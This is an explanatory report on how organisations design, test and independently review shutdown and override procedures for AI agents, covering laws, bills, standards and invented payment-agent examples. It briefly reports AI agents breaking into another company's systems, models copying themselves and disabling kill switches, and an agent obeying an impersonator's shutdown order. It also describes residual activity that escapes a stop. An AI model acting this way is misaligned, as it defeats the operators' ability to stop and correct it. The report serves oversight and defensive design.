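# Independent Review and Testing of Shutdown and Override Procedures for AI Systems

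## What shutdown and override procedures are, and what it means to validate them

Organisations that run AI systems need ways for people to stop, correct or overrule them. An intervention procedure is the written steps for doing this, including who may give the order and what must happen afterwards. A stop command is only one part of such a procedure. Suppose a retailer uses a customer-service agent, a program built on a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds by itself. At two in the morning, the agent starts refunding purchases that nobody has returned. The engineers have built a working command that ends the agent's process within a second. The employee on duty can see the refunds going out, but she doesn't know whether she is allowed to use the command, whom she would have to call first, or whether refunds already in the queue will still go through after the agent stops.

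Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations are in this position. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, 56 percent of respondents did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39 percent did not know whether they had a documented process for shutting one down or overriding it (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12 percent reported a documented process that their organisation tests regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. In an early release of results from the same poll (ISACA, 2026), 32 percent believed they could halt a system within an hour, but the question measured only their belief, not whether they could do it.

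### The mechanism and the procedure

A stop mechanism is a piece of equipment, such as a button, a command, or a digital key that an administrator can cancel. The stop path is the technical chain that runs from a person's command to the end of the system's activity. A procedure has to give people what they need to use that path. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt escalators, chemical plants, trains and now AI, Perez (2026) calls a switch a technical artifact and stopping a legal and institutional practice. Whoever designs the practice has to decide what people can interrupt and at which point, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whether only an expert's knowledge counts or any bystander's. Engineers can determine what is interruptible, but the organisation has to decide the rest, including the triggers, which are the observations that oblige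 or permit someone to start the procedure.

One of Perez's cases involves a very simple shutdown mechanism, the stop button on an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The escalator had a stop button both times, though two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference.

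An AI agent can also stop too readily. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator privileges because a stranger told it to, after changing his display name to match the owner's. The shutdown worked, but nobody had arranged a check on who was giving the order. When the AI is part of a product bought from another company, it may be unclear who is entitled to order a shutdown. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether it is the vendor or the customer's chief information officer.

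A rule that OpenAI adopted in 2026 shows what a procedure adds to a command. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule specifies what triggers a response and who must act. Unlike a shutdown button, it also determines what happens if the responders can't decide.

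### Halt, correction and override

Halting a system means ending all of its activity or a chosen part of it. Axios reports that MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. The retailer's night operator might want to end only the conversation in which refunds are going wrong, or every conversation the agent is having.

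Correction means changing the system so that it can keep running. The retailer could lower the amount the agent may refund without asking a person, or rewrite the agent's instructions. Rollback is a form of correction in which engineers return the system to an earlier version or state. If the trouble began with Tuesday's update, for example, they reinstall Monday's version. Rollback restores the software but doesn't recover money the agent has already refunded.

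In an override, a person replaces or reverses one output or action while the system keeps running. For example, a clerk cancels a single refund, or a loan officer approves an applicant whom a scoring system has turned down. Many agent products offer overrides through an approval gate, where the agent is supposed to wait for a person's yes or no before it does anything sensitive. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, five of which have such a gate. In all five, the gate paused only its own branch of the work. Another action running in parallel went ahead during the pause, so a person who then answered no was too late to prevent it. Khan's small test programs show that this can happen, but not how often it does. In more natural test tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault was not triggered.

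Halting is the most drastic of these interventions, and it can itself cause harm, since other services may depend on the system. This risk is the reason for the idea of a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the stopped system, and everything it was acting on, without further harm. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase for high-risk systems but, as Perez points out, leaves open what counts as one. Chemical engineers have worked with the problem for longer. A running reactor keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that operators wanted to avoid, so trained staff shut the plant down in a set order.

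The order of steps also matters when shutting down agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so shutting down the agent triggers the task. An operator has to disable that task first, and if a service must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over before the agent is shut down. Lu writes about agents under test, but a company could easily build the same arrangement into a customer-facing system as a backup in case the agent crashes.

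### What a stop has to reach

A large AI system runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios puts it. The system also has several kinds of components. The model itself only produces output, and separate programs act on it. When a model is asked to send an email, for example, it outputs a request, and a program that holds the mailbox password sends the email. Perez concludes that output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until a program executes it, and that because this program is ordinary software, ordinary measures such as cancelling a key or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces.

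The layers of a deployed agent look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it consists of | How people can stop it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that training produced | Withdraw or lock the file | Copies that servers have already loaded |
| Servers that run the model | Machines that load the weights and compute the output | Shut them down or block access to them | Programs the agent launched elsewhere; jobs waiting in queues |
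| Scheduling software | The program that gives the model its task, carries out its requests and starts the next step | Cancel the task or end the process | Sub-agents, timers, remote jobs |
| Tools and credentials | Mailboxes, databases and payment services, with the passwords and digital keys that open them | Revoke the keys or close the accounts | Further keys obtained with the old ones; requests a service has already accepted |
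| Effects outside | Messages, payments, changes to other organisations' systems | Ask the recipients to cancel or reverse them | Whatever the recipients cannot or will not reverse |

Specialists divide the stack in different ways. The US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance in October 2026 on incidents in which agents exceed their limits during training and testing. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* objects that the guidance's list of layers to monitor includes the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, but leaves out identities and access tokens. The article's author co-founded a security company and has an interest in the subject, but the objection is fair, because a deployed agent does most of its work through such tokens. The guidance does include them in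 its response steps. According to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, these steps include cutting off the agent's execution, disabling the passwords and keys it could have used, rebuilding the affected environments from verified copies, and searching for any way back in that it left behind.

Ending one process does not necessarily stop the rest of the system. A process is one running program on one machine. If it launches a second program, the second can outlive it. If it puts a job in a queue, the queue may store the job so that a crash doesn't lose it, and a deliberate stop affects the queue in much the same way as a crash. Engineers want this durability because long tasks would be too fragile without it. Lu adds delegated work, scheduled actions and saved instructions that other programs may read after the agent has stopped. Residual activity is anything of this kind that continues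 after someone has declared the system stopped.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a hypothetical case in which an operator takes every expected step to stop an agent's work and is still wrong to think it has stopped. Acting under one customer's authorisation, the agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the key that the agent started with, and sees the process exit. These observations are all accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker program on another machine can still pick it up and, for example, turn the reservation into a purchase. Deleting the worker would be a crude fix, because it may also be doing legitimate work for somebody else.

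Zhu and Wang want operators to have three possible answers after a stop: the withdrawn authority has no route left to a new effect, something is known to be live, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. A timeout never counts as success. This matters in practice because the protocols agents commonly use to hand tasks to tools and to each other treat cancellation as a request to cooperate, so a confirmation means only that the other end accepted the request or tried to act on it. Khan observed in running code that when tools ran on a separate thread, an effect could occur after the caller had already received the word "cancelled".

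Divided ownership makes shutdown harder still. The developer of a model, the company that deploys it and the firm that rents out the servers can each stop part of the system, but in Perez's analysis none of them can stop all of it. Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 similarly observed that an agent with access to many tools and connected services may keep operating after staff have isolated one host, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Once an agent's effects have spread outside the organisation, an outside party may have to stop them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from.

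### Verification and validation

Verifying a procedure means checking whether it is correct and complete, against both its specification and the system as built. Validating it means checking whether the people who will use it can achieve its purpose with it under realistic conditions. Either check may reveal gaps, which are missing, wrong, ambiguous or unworkable elements that could make an intervention fail or do harm.

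Almost any shutdown procedure could include the instruction "Revoke the agent's credentials." An engineer verifying it would begin by listing those credentials. There may be more than expected, since an agent can use one key to obtain others and pass them to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "legal kill switch" that relies on revocation passing down that whole chain. Even then, the other party to a transaction can refuse the agent only once it learns of the revocation or the credential expires.

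The engineer would also want to know what "revoke" does in this system. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity. An agent that has lost only its session may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which remain a dormant threat. Zhu and Wang add that some operations need a valid key only when a program prepares them, so revoking the key before the program carries them out does not stop them.

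To establish whether the revocation worked, Lu proposes an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. The verifier keeps its criteria and records where neither the agents nor the shutdown software can alter them. A pass confirms only the conditions that the verifier checked.

A shutdown instruction can be technically correct and still be impossible for the person on duty to carry out. Suppose every key is on the list, and revoking them does end the agent's access. The woman on the night shift still can't revoke them, because only administrators can open the page for doing so, and both of them work days. The agent appears there under the name of a service account she has never heard of. One of its keys also runs the shop's checkout, and nobody has told her whether she may take the checkout down.

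The opposite failure is just as possible. A well-drilled operator could revoke all the listed keys in forty seconds while the system keeps paying refunds with a key that nobody listed.

Pilots mostly don't follow the rule for unstable approaches to the runway, even though the rule is clear and the equipment is sound. They are supposed to abandon the landing and go around, but according to a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez, they do so in only about 3 percent of cases. Inspecting the aircraft or reading the rule would not have revealed this. ISACA sees the same difficulty in security work generally, where staff may be unable to execute a control when they face time pressure, business dependency and uncertainty at once.

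The terms "validation" and "verification" are not used consistently. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators following the October guidance should "validate" that shutdown mechanisms, logging and other containment layers are functional before they restart agents. This checks whether the technical controls work, which is verification. An organisation could complete it without learning whether its night-shift staff could carry out a shutdown.

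### Why the authors' own check is suspect

The people who wrote a procedure are usually the first to check it. They know the system better than anyone, but even an honest check by them is suspect. A writer who reads "revoke the agent's credentials" already knows which page to open and what the account is called, so she fills in the missing steps from memory without noticing they are missing. If she believed while writing that the agent held one key, she will look for one key while checking. She may also be under pressure from a deadline and a manager waiting to sign.

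Asking a close colleague may not help much. Lu warns that several supervisors judging an agent's actions may rely on the same incorrect information or overlook the same risks, so their agreement does not establish safety. The same applies to two engineers who learned the system from the same diagram.

An independent reviewer is a person or body that did not write the procedure and does not depend on its authors for methods, orders or money, though independence comes in degrees. The Vanguard USA reports that the October guidance recommends bringing in independent external auditors to assess controls, monitoring and incident detection. An outsider has to work from the written procedure, and may get stuck where the night operator would. But an outsider may also be given the authors' diagram, never learn that both administrators work days, and write a long report on wording that misses the unlisted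 key. Finding out whether independent reviewers catch more gaps than authors do, and whether the additional gaps would make a stop fail, requires comparisons in which both have checked the same procedure.

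## What laws require and what AI developers have published

Few organisations will pay an outsider to check their shutdown procedure unless they are required to. A law could require an organisation to have a way to shut down its AI system, to test it, and to have it checked by a reviewer independent of the people who created it. Most of what lawmakers had written by the end of November 2026 covers only the first of these requirements. Much of it is not yet law, since the measures that newspapers call kill-switch legislation are mostly bills in Congress or recommendations to the California legislature.

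### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it disregard, override or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves the provider some room for judgement.

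The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to put in place. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system may therefore receive part of its stop procedure as software and part as instructions, and a gap in either could make the procedure fail. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The retailer's night operator lacked that authority, but the retailer would probably not have this duty because a refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

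Article 9 requires the provider to test a high-risk system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 14, so the testing has to cover the stop button. But the Act doesn't prescribe how to test it. A provider could arguably pass by pressing the button on a prototype in its own laboratory, even though the bank's installation has queues, keys and night staff that the prototype lacked.

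Before the sale, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment under Article 43, a formal check that the system complies with the Act. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider's own assessment is legally enough. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves an outside body.

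None of these duties applies yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026, in what Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) describes as the first major amendment to the Act. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Bills in the US Congress

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). The most detailed proposal for a mandatory stop is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would cover a company that offers an AI system to others if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year and the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than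 $100 million.

Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

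The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. The definition includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and any interference by anyone with a lawful shutdown instruction. After such an incident, DHS could order a slowdown or a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which DHS would verify through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in effect in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

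That inspection is the only independent check the bill requires, and it comes after the emergency. The bill does not require a company to test its stop beforehand or to show that its staff can use it, though DHS might add a test when it writes the rules. A company that discovers a technical defect and corrects it within 30 days has not violated the law, so it has little to fear from running a drill and finding a broken stop. But the 30 days start at discovery, so this exception does not make testing any more necessary, and a company that never runs a drill may discover the defect only when it needs the stop.

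The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. It applies only to incidents that happen outside structured testing, and only to companies that make the technology available to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

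A second House proposal, made the same day by six members from both parties, would have developers of the most powerful models submit them to independent security audits by auditors whom the Department of Commerce accredits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Reuters doesn't name the bill, but it is probably the FRONTIER Act, which has a neighbouring number and also deals with outside audits. As introduced, that act would stop states from imposing their own new requirements for audits, risk transparency and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of the act's two lead sponsors, outlined a version on 19 November that would leave stricter state laws in place, but she had not yet published the text. The auditors' standards would determine whether a security audit covers shutdown procedures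 at all.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September 2026, concerns organisations that use AI agents. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, it would direct NIST to write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of the agents on a network, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them, and revoking their access at any time. An inventory would help with the problem of unlisted keys. Common Dreams calls the guidelines voluntary, although federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The sponsors' summary of the bill includes no duty to rehearse revoking access.

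Senator John Kennedy's simpler AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The objection did not defeat the bill itself.

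A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further and would ban artificial superintelligence. Tom's Guide reports in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* that it would create a federal department with the power to inspect advanced models before release and to order dangerous systems disconnected or made inoperative. This bill is also in committee.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators of both parties told the Associated Press in September that they expected none of this legislation to advance. The midterm elections have since changed its chances somewhat. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety laws for frontier models (the most advanced ones), but considers the laws'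 scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to put a shutdown capability in place before training a model, to write down the conditions under which they would use it, and, from 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reports. He then convened a group of experts to advise the state.

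California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has no shutdown requirement. It creates a way to report critical safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty for companies that don't comply, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). Large developers must also publish a framework covering how they respond to such incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer could comply with either law by describing how it would respond to an incident, even if it had never tested that response.

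On 18 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Newsom issued an executive order convening a new expert group. One of the order's questions was how companies and the state could ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. The order also directed state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News. The expert group's 18 November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, took up the separate question of whether developers must use these reviewers.

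The report recommends that the state require developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. Officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to act, and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts also want compulsory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state would license the auditors and withdraw licences from those who lose their independence. The experts suggest that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

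A duty to demonstrate a shutdown would require more than the AI Kill Switch Act does, because a company can believe for years that it has a capability it has never used. How much more would depend on the demonstration. If a company's best engineers stop an idle model at a time they choose, they verify part of the stop path but don't show whether the night shift could do the same. The state would learn much more if an assessor chose the time and the scenario.

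These are still only recommendations. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". The report also covers only catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, so it does not apply to systems such as a retailer's refund agent.

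### The dispute over mandatory kill switches

Supporters of a mandatory switch start from the aim of making sure that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", which Moran called stewardship in a statement from Ted Lieu's office. Few people would dispute that aim, but critics doubt that a switch would work, fear the damage it could do, or object to how many systems it would cover.

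Some doubt that a kill switch would work, because advanced models may resist it. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have already caught models trying to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. Axios adds that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Perez answers that a company can stop the software that acts on a model's output. That is persuasive as long as the company controls every machine involved, but much less so once a copy is running on someone else's. The possibility of resistance is a better reason to test the switch under hostile conditions than to have no switch.

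A switch also can't stop models whose weights the developer has published, because anyone can run a copy. When asked about the bill on CNBC in August, Lieu replied that advanced closed-weight models, which stay on their developers' servers, were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). That is a good reason to cover closed models now, but it doesn't solve the problem of open-weight models.

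Others worry about the harm that a shutdown would do. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out that companies increasingly rely on frontier models for their work, and that a government order could take one away without warning. It suggests that customers have a second model they can switch to immediately. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this concern, since DHS would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider moves to backup systems. But an untested backup may fail in the same emergency as the switch.

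The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) claims that the switch is itself the danger. That fear is realistic in at least one respect, because an attacker could use the switch to cause harm. The agent that obeyed a stranger's order to shut itself down shows how this could happen, and a switch for a model that hospitals and power companies depend on would be a far more attractive target. Reviewers therefore have to check whether unauthorized people can operate the switch, as well as whether it works for those who are authorized.

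Paul objected in the Senate to the proposal's breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this because another study could cause further delay, Anews reports. Paul's objection has some force against an open-ended mandate but less against Lieu's bill, whose thresholds exclude nearly everyone except the largest developers. Even under that bill, a hospital whose prescription software runs on a covered model would lose the software when the developer obeyed an order.

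The bills also differ over who may use the switch. Kennedy would leave the decision to the companies, Lieu would let DHS give orders as well, and California's experts would have the state step in when a company refuses. This difference may matter less in a fast-moving incident, because a company could take up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it to DHS, while OpenAI's own rule for alerts sets a limit of 30 minutes. Even if the government could order a shutdown, the response in the first hours would depend almost entirely on the company's own procedure.

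### Standards and guidance

Voluntary standards offer more on testing. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve. Under Manage 2.4, the organisation should have and apply mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It should also assign responsibilities that people understand. A thorough reviewer would check the shutdown command and also ask operators, including those on night shifts, what they think their responsibilities are. Another outcome, Measure 1.3, calls for assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an organisation can follow the framework without hiring an outsider.

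ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), an international technical specification, treats controllability as a property that engineers can design and examine. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state and change it, how control passes from the system to a person or another controller, what resources the transfer takes, and how to handle uncertainty during it. It also sets out approaches to verification and validation. In the refund case, the engineers would have to show that the operator can see what the agent is doing and stop it. They would also have to show what happens to a half-finished refund when she takes over.

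IEEE 7009 (2024), a standard for fail-safe design in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. A scale is useful because stops are rarely perfect. A system that halts but leaves two queued jobs running is better than one that leaves two hundred, and a pass-or-fail result would not show the difference.

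Organisations can ignore all three documents unless a contract or a regulator refers to them. The same would be true of the shutdown standards that the AI Kill Switch Act would have DHS publish within 180 days, because the bill makes them voluntary.

### What developers have published

Several large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Some terms that should trigger action, such as "severe", have no measurable conditions attached. For loss of control, the companies typically describe open research directions rather than safeguards.

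A reviewer can't test compliance with a framework that permits a pause but never requires anyone to order one, because the company complies whether or not it pauses. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much easier to check, since an assessor can raise an alert and time the response.

No company scored above C+ overall in the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The lowest marks were for existential safety, a category that assesses work on preventing loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The grades are averages of assessments by experts, who did not audit the companies' systems.

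A low grade of this kind shows that the graders saw too little evidence of good practice. The company may have no plan, or it may have a detailed plan that it keeps private because publishing it would help an attacker. The same applies to the grades for containment plans and circuit-breaking that Guidelight AI Standards published in August 2026. High grades also call for caution, because a company can earn one with a well-written public document even if its shutdown mechanism does not work.

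The table gives the position at the end of November 2026. "None reported" means that published accounts of a bill mention no such duty.

| Instrument | Status | Must a stop exist? | Must anyone test it? | Must someone independent check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law; duties apply from December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes | Yes, within general testing before sale | Usually not; an outside body for some biometric systems and products |
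| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in House committee | Yes | No | Only after a government order |
| House bill on accredited auditors | Bill | None reported | None reported | Yes, for the security of the model |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Bill | Standards on revoking agents' access | None reported | None reported |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill; objection blocked fast passage | Yes | None reported | None reported |
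| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Law; RAISE applies from January 2027 | No | No | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law | No | No | They set up and register reviewers |
| California expert report | Recommendation | Yes | Yes, by demonstration | Yes |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes, every year |
| NIST framework | Voluntary | Yes | In general terms | Independent assessors or internal experts |
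| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Voluntary | Yes, as controllability | Yes | No |
| IEEE 7009 | Voluntary | Yes, as fail-safe design | Yes | Offers a basis for certification |

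## Writing a procedure that can be tested

Two people who watched the same incident could disagree about whether the staff had followed the instruction "Stop the agent promptly if it behaves abnormally." One of them might think twenty minutes was prompt. The writer can prevent this by stating who does what, by when, and which record will show that it was done. A reviewer can then check the instruction against the system and time someone carrying it out.

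Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The company and all its figures are invented. The agent works in 40 parallel sessions, and each can send a payment every 20 seconds, so together they can send 120 a minute. One evening, after somebody changes the invoice database, the agent starts paying invoices that the company has already paid. The company could word each element of its intervention procedure badly or well:

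| Element | Vague wording | Testable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | "Keep a list of agents and their access." | "Every hour, the scheduler exports all running sessions and every key that can send a payment. The duty officer can open the latest export herself." |
| Trigger | "Act if payments look unusual." | "Start this procedure if the agent pays two invoices twice within ten minutes, or if an hour's total exceeds double the highest of the past 90 days." |
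| Authority | "Management decides whether to stop." | "The duty officer may order any stop below without asking anyone. If she does not answer a page within three minutes, the shift engineer may." |
| Graded actions | "Take proportionate action." | "If the fault affects one supplier, block that supplier. If it affects more, or you cannot tell within two minutes, pause all 40 sessions." |
| Safe state | "Bring the system to a safe condition." | "No session can send a payment, the bank is holding everything it has not settled, and staff can pay the suppliers on the urgent list by hand." |
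| Confirmation | "Check that the agent has stopped." | "For ten minutes after the stop, the bank's own record shows no new instruction from any listed key. If the record is unavailable, treat the agent as running." |
| Notification | "Inform the relevant parties." | "Within 15 minutes of the stop, the duty officer phones the bank's fraud desk and the finance director. Both numbers are on page 2." |
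| Restart | "Resume when the issue is resolved." | "The finance director signs after a test copy has processed 200 old invoices without a duplicate. One session runs for an hour before the other 39 start." |

### Running copies and credentials

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived where possible. It also advises organisations to consider an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could reach. This includes the keys programs use to call a service, permissions users have granted to an application, keys for logging in to remote machines, and sessions already logged in.

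Following this advice makes a stop much easier to carry out. If the payment agent has its own identity, the duty officer can cut it off without cutting off the program that pays salaries. Short-lived keys limit the damage from an incomplete inventory. For example, if a session holds an unlisted key that expires after ten minutes and that the agent can't renew, the session can send at most 30 more payments.

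A reviewer should test the inventory in both directions. She first checks that each session and key listed in it exists. That check can't find a key that nobody listed, so she also picks payments at random from the bank's record and checks that the session and key behind each one are in the inventory.

The inventory should also state its boundary. An opinion piece in Gulf News points out that a provider's control over its own service doesn't automatically extend to copies of the model that others run independently. If one of the company's subsidiaries runs its own copy of the payment agent, the procedure should either include that copy or state that the duty officer's stop won't reach it.

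### Triggers and the time they allow

Even the largest developers have had trouble writing triggers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry's safety frameworks had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A company that pays invoices has an easier task because its years of records show what normal payments look like.

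But a trigger based only on single actions can miss an agent that goes wrong through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a 2026 study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. The company's trigger therefore combines a duplicate count, which catches an anticipated fault, with an hourly total, which may catch an unanticipated one. Staff must act on either one. If a trigger only permits action, the procedure must state that, or a drill can't show whether someone who did nothing made a mistake.

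The company also has to decide how quickly people must act. Suppose they need 5 minutes to detect the fault, 30 to decide what to do and 2 to execute the stop. At 120 payments a minute, the agent could send up to 4,440 payments in those 37 minutes, including 3,600 during the decision. Making the stop command twice as fast would prevent at most 120 payments. If staff paused the agent before investigating, they would avoid the 30-minute delay and the maximum would fall to 840.

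These are upper limits, since some sessions will be idle and some payments will be correct. They are also guesses until the company measures execution time on the running system and decision time in drills. But even a rough budget shows which part of the procedure needs the most work.

Pausing first has a price, because the staff will also pause the agent for alarms that turn out to be false. Suppose the investigation takes 30 minutes either way. When the alarm is real, waiting lets out up to 3,600 wrong payments. When it is false, pausing delays up to 3,600 good ones. If *p* is the share of alarms that are real, pausing first is cheaper when

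*p* × (cost of a wrong payment) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a delayed payment).

If a wrong payment costs fifty times as much as a delayed one, the company should pause the agent first even if only one alarm in fifty is real. Most suppliers won't notice a payment that arrives half an hour late, so the case for pausing an invoice agent is strong, though it would be weaker for an agent that dispatches ambulances. The formula leaves out how people adapt. After a month of false stops, the staff may start looking for ways to keep the agent running through an alarm.

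### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is an example of such a choice. Responders must pause an agent unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes. According to Digital Trends, the company described the rule in a letter to members of Congress dated 2 September 2026, which Reuters reviewed. Gulf News reports that the 30 minutes start when the system pages the responders.

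The main advantage of OpenAI's rule is that uncertainty among the responders leads to a pause, which they don't have to defend to a manager who wanted the work to continue. Under an ordinary procedure, the system keeps running until someone is confident enough of the danger to order a stop.

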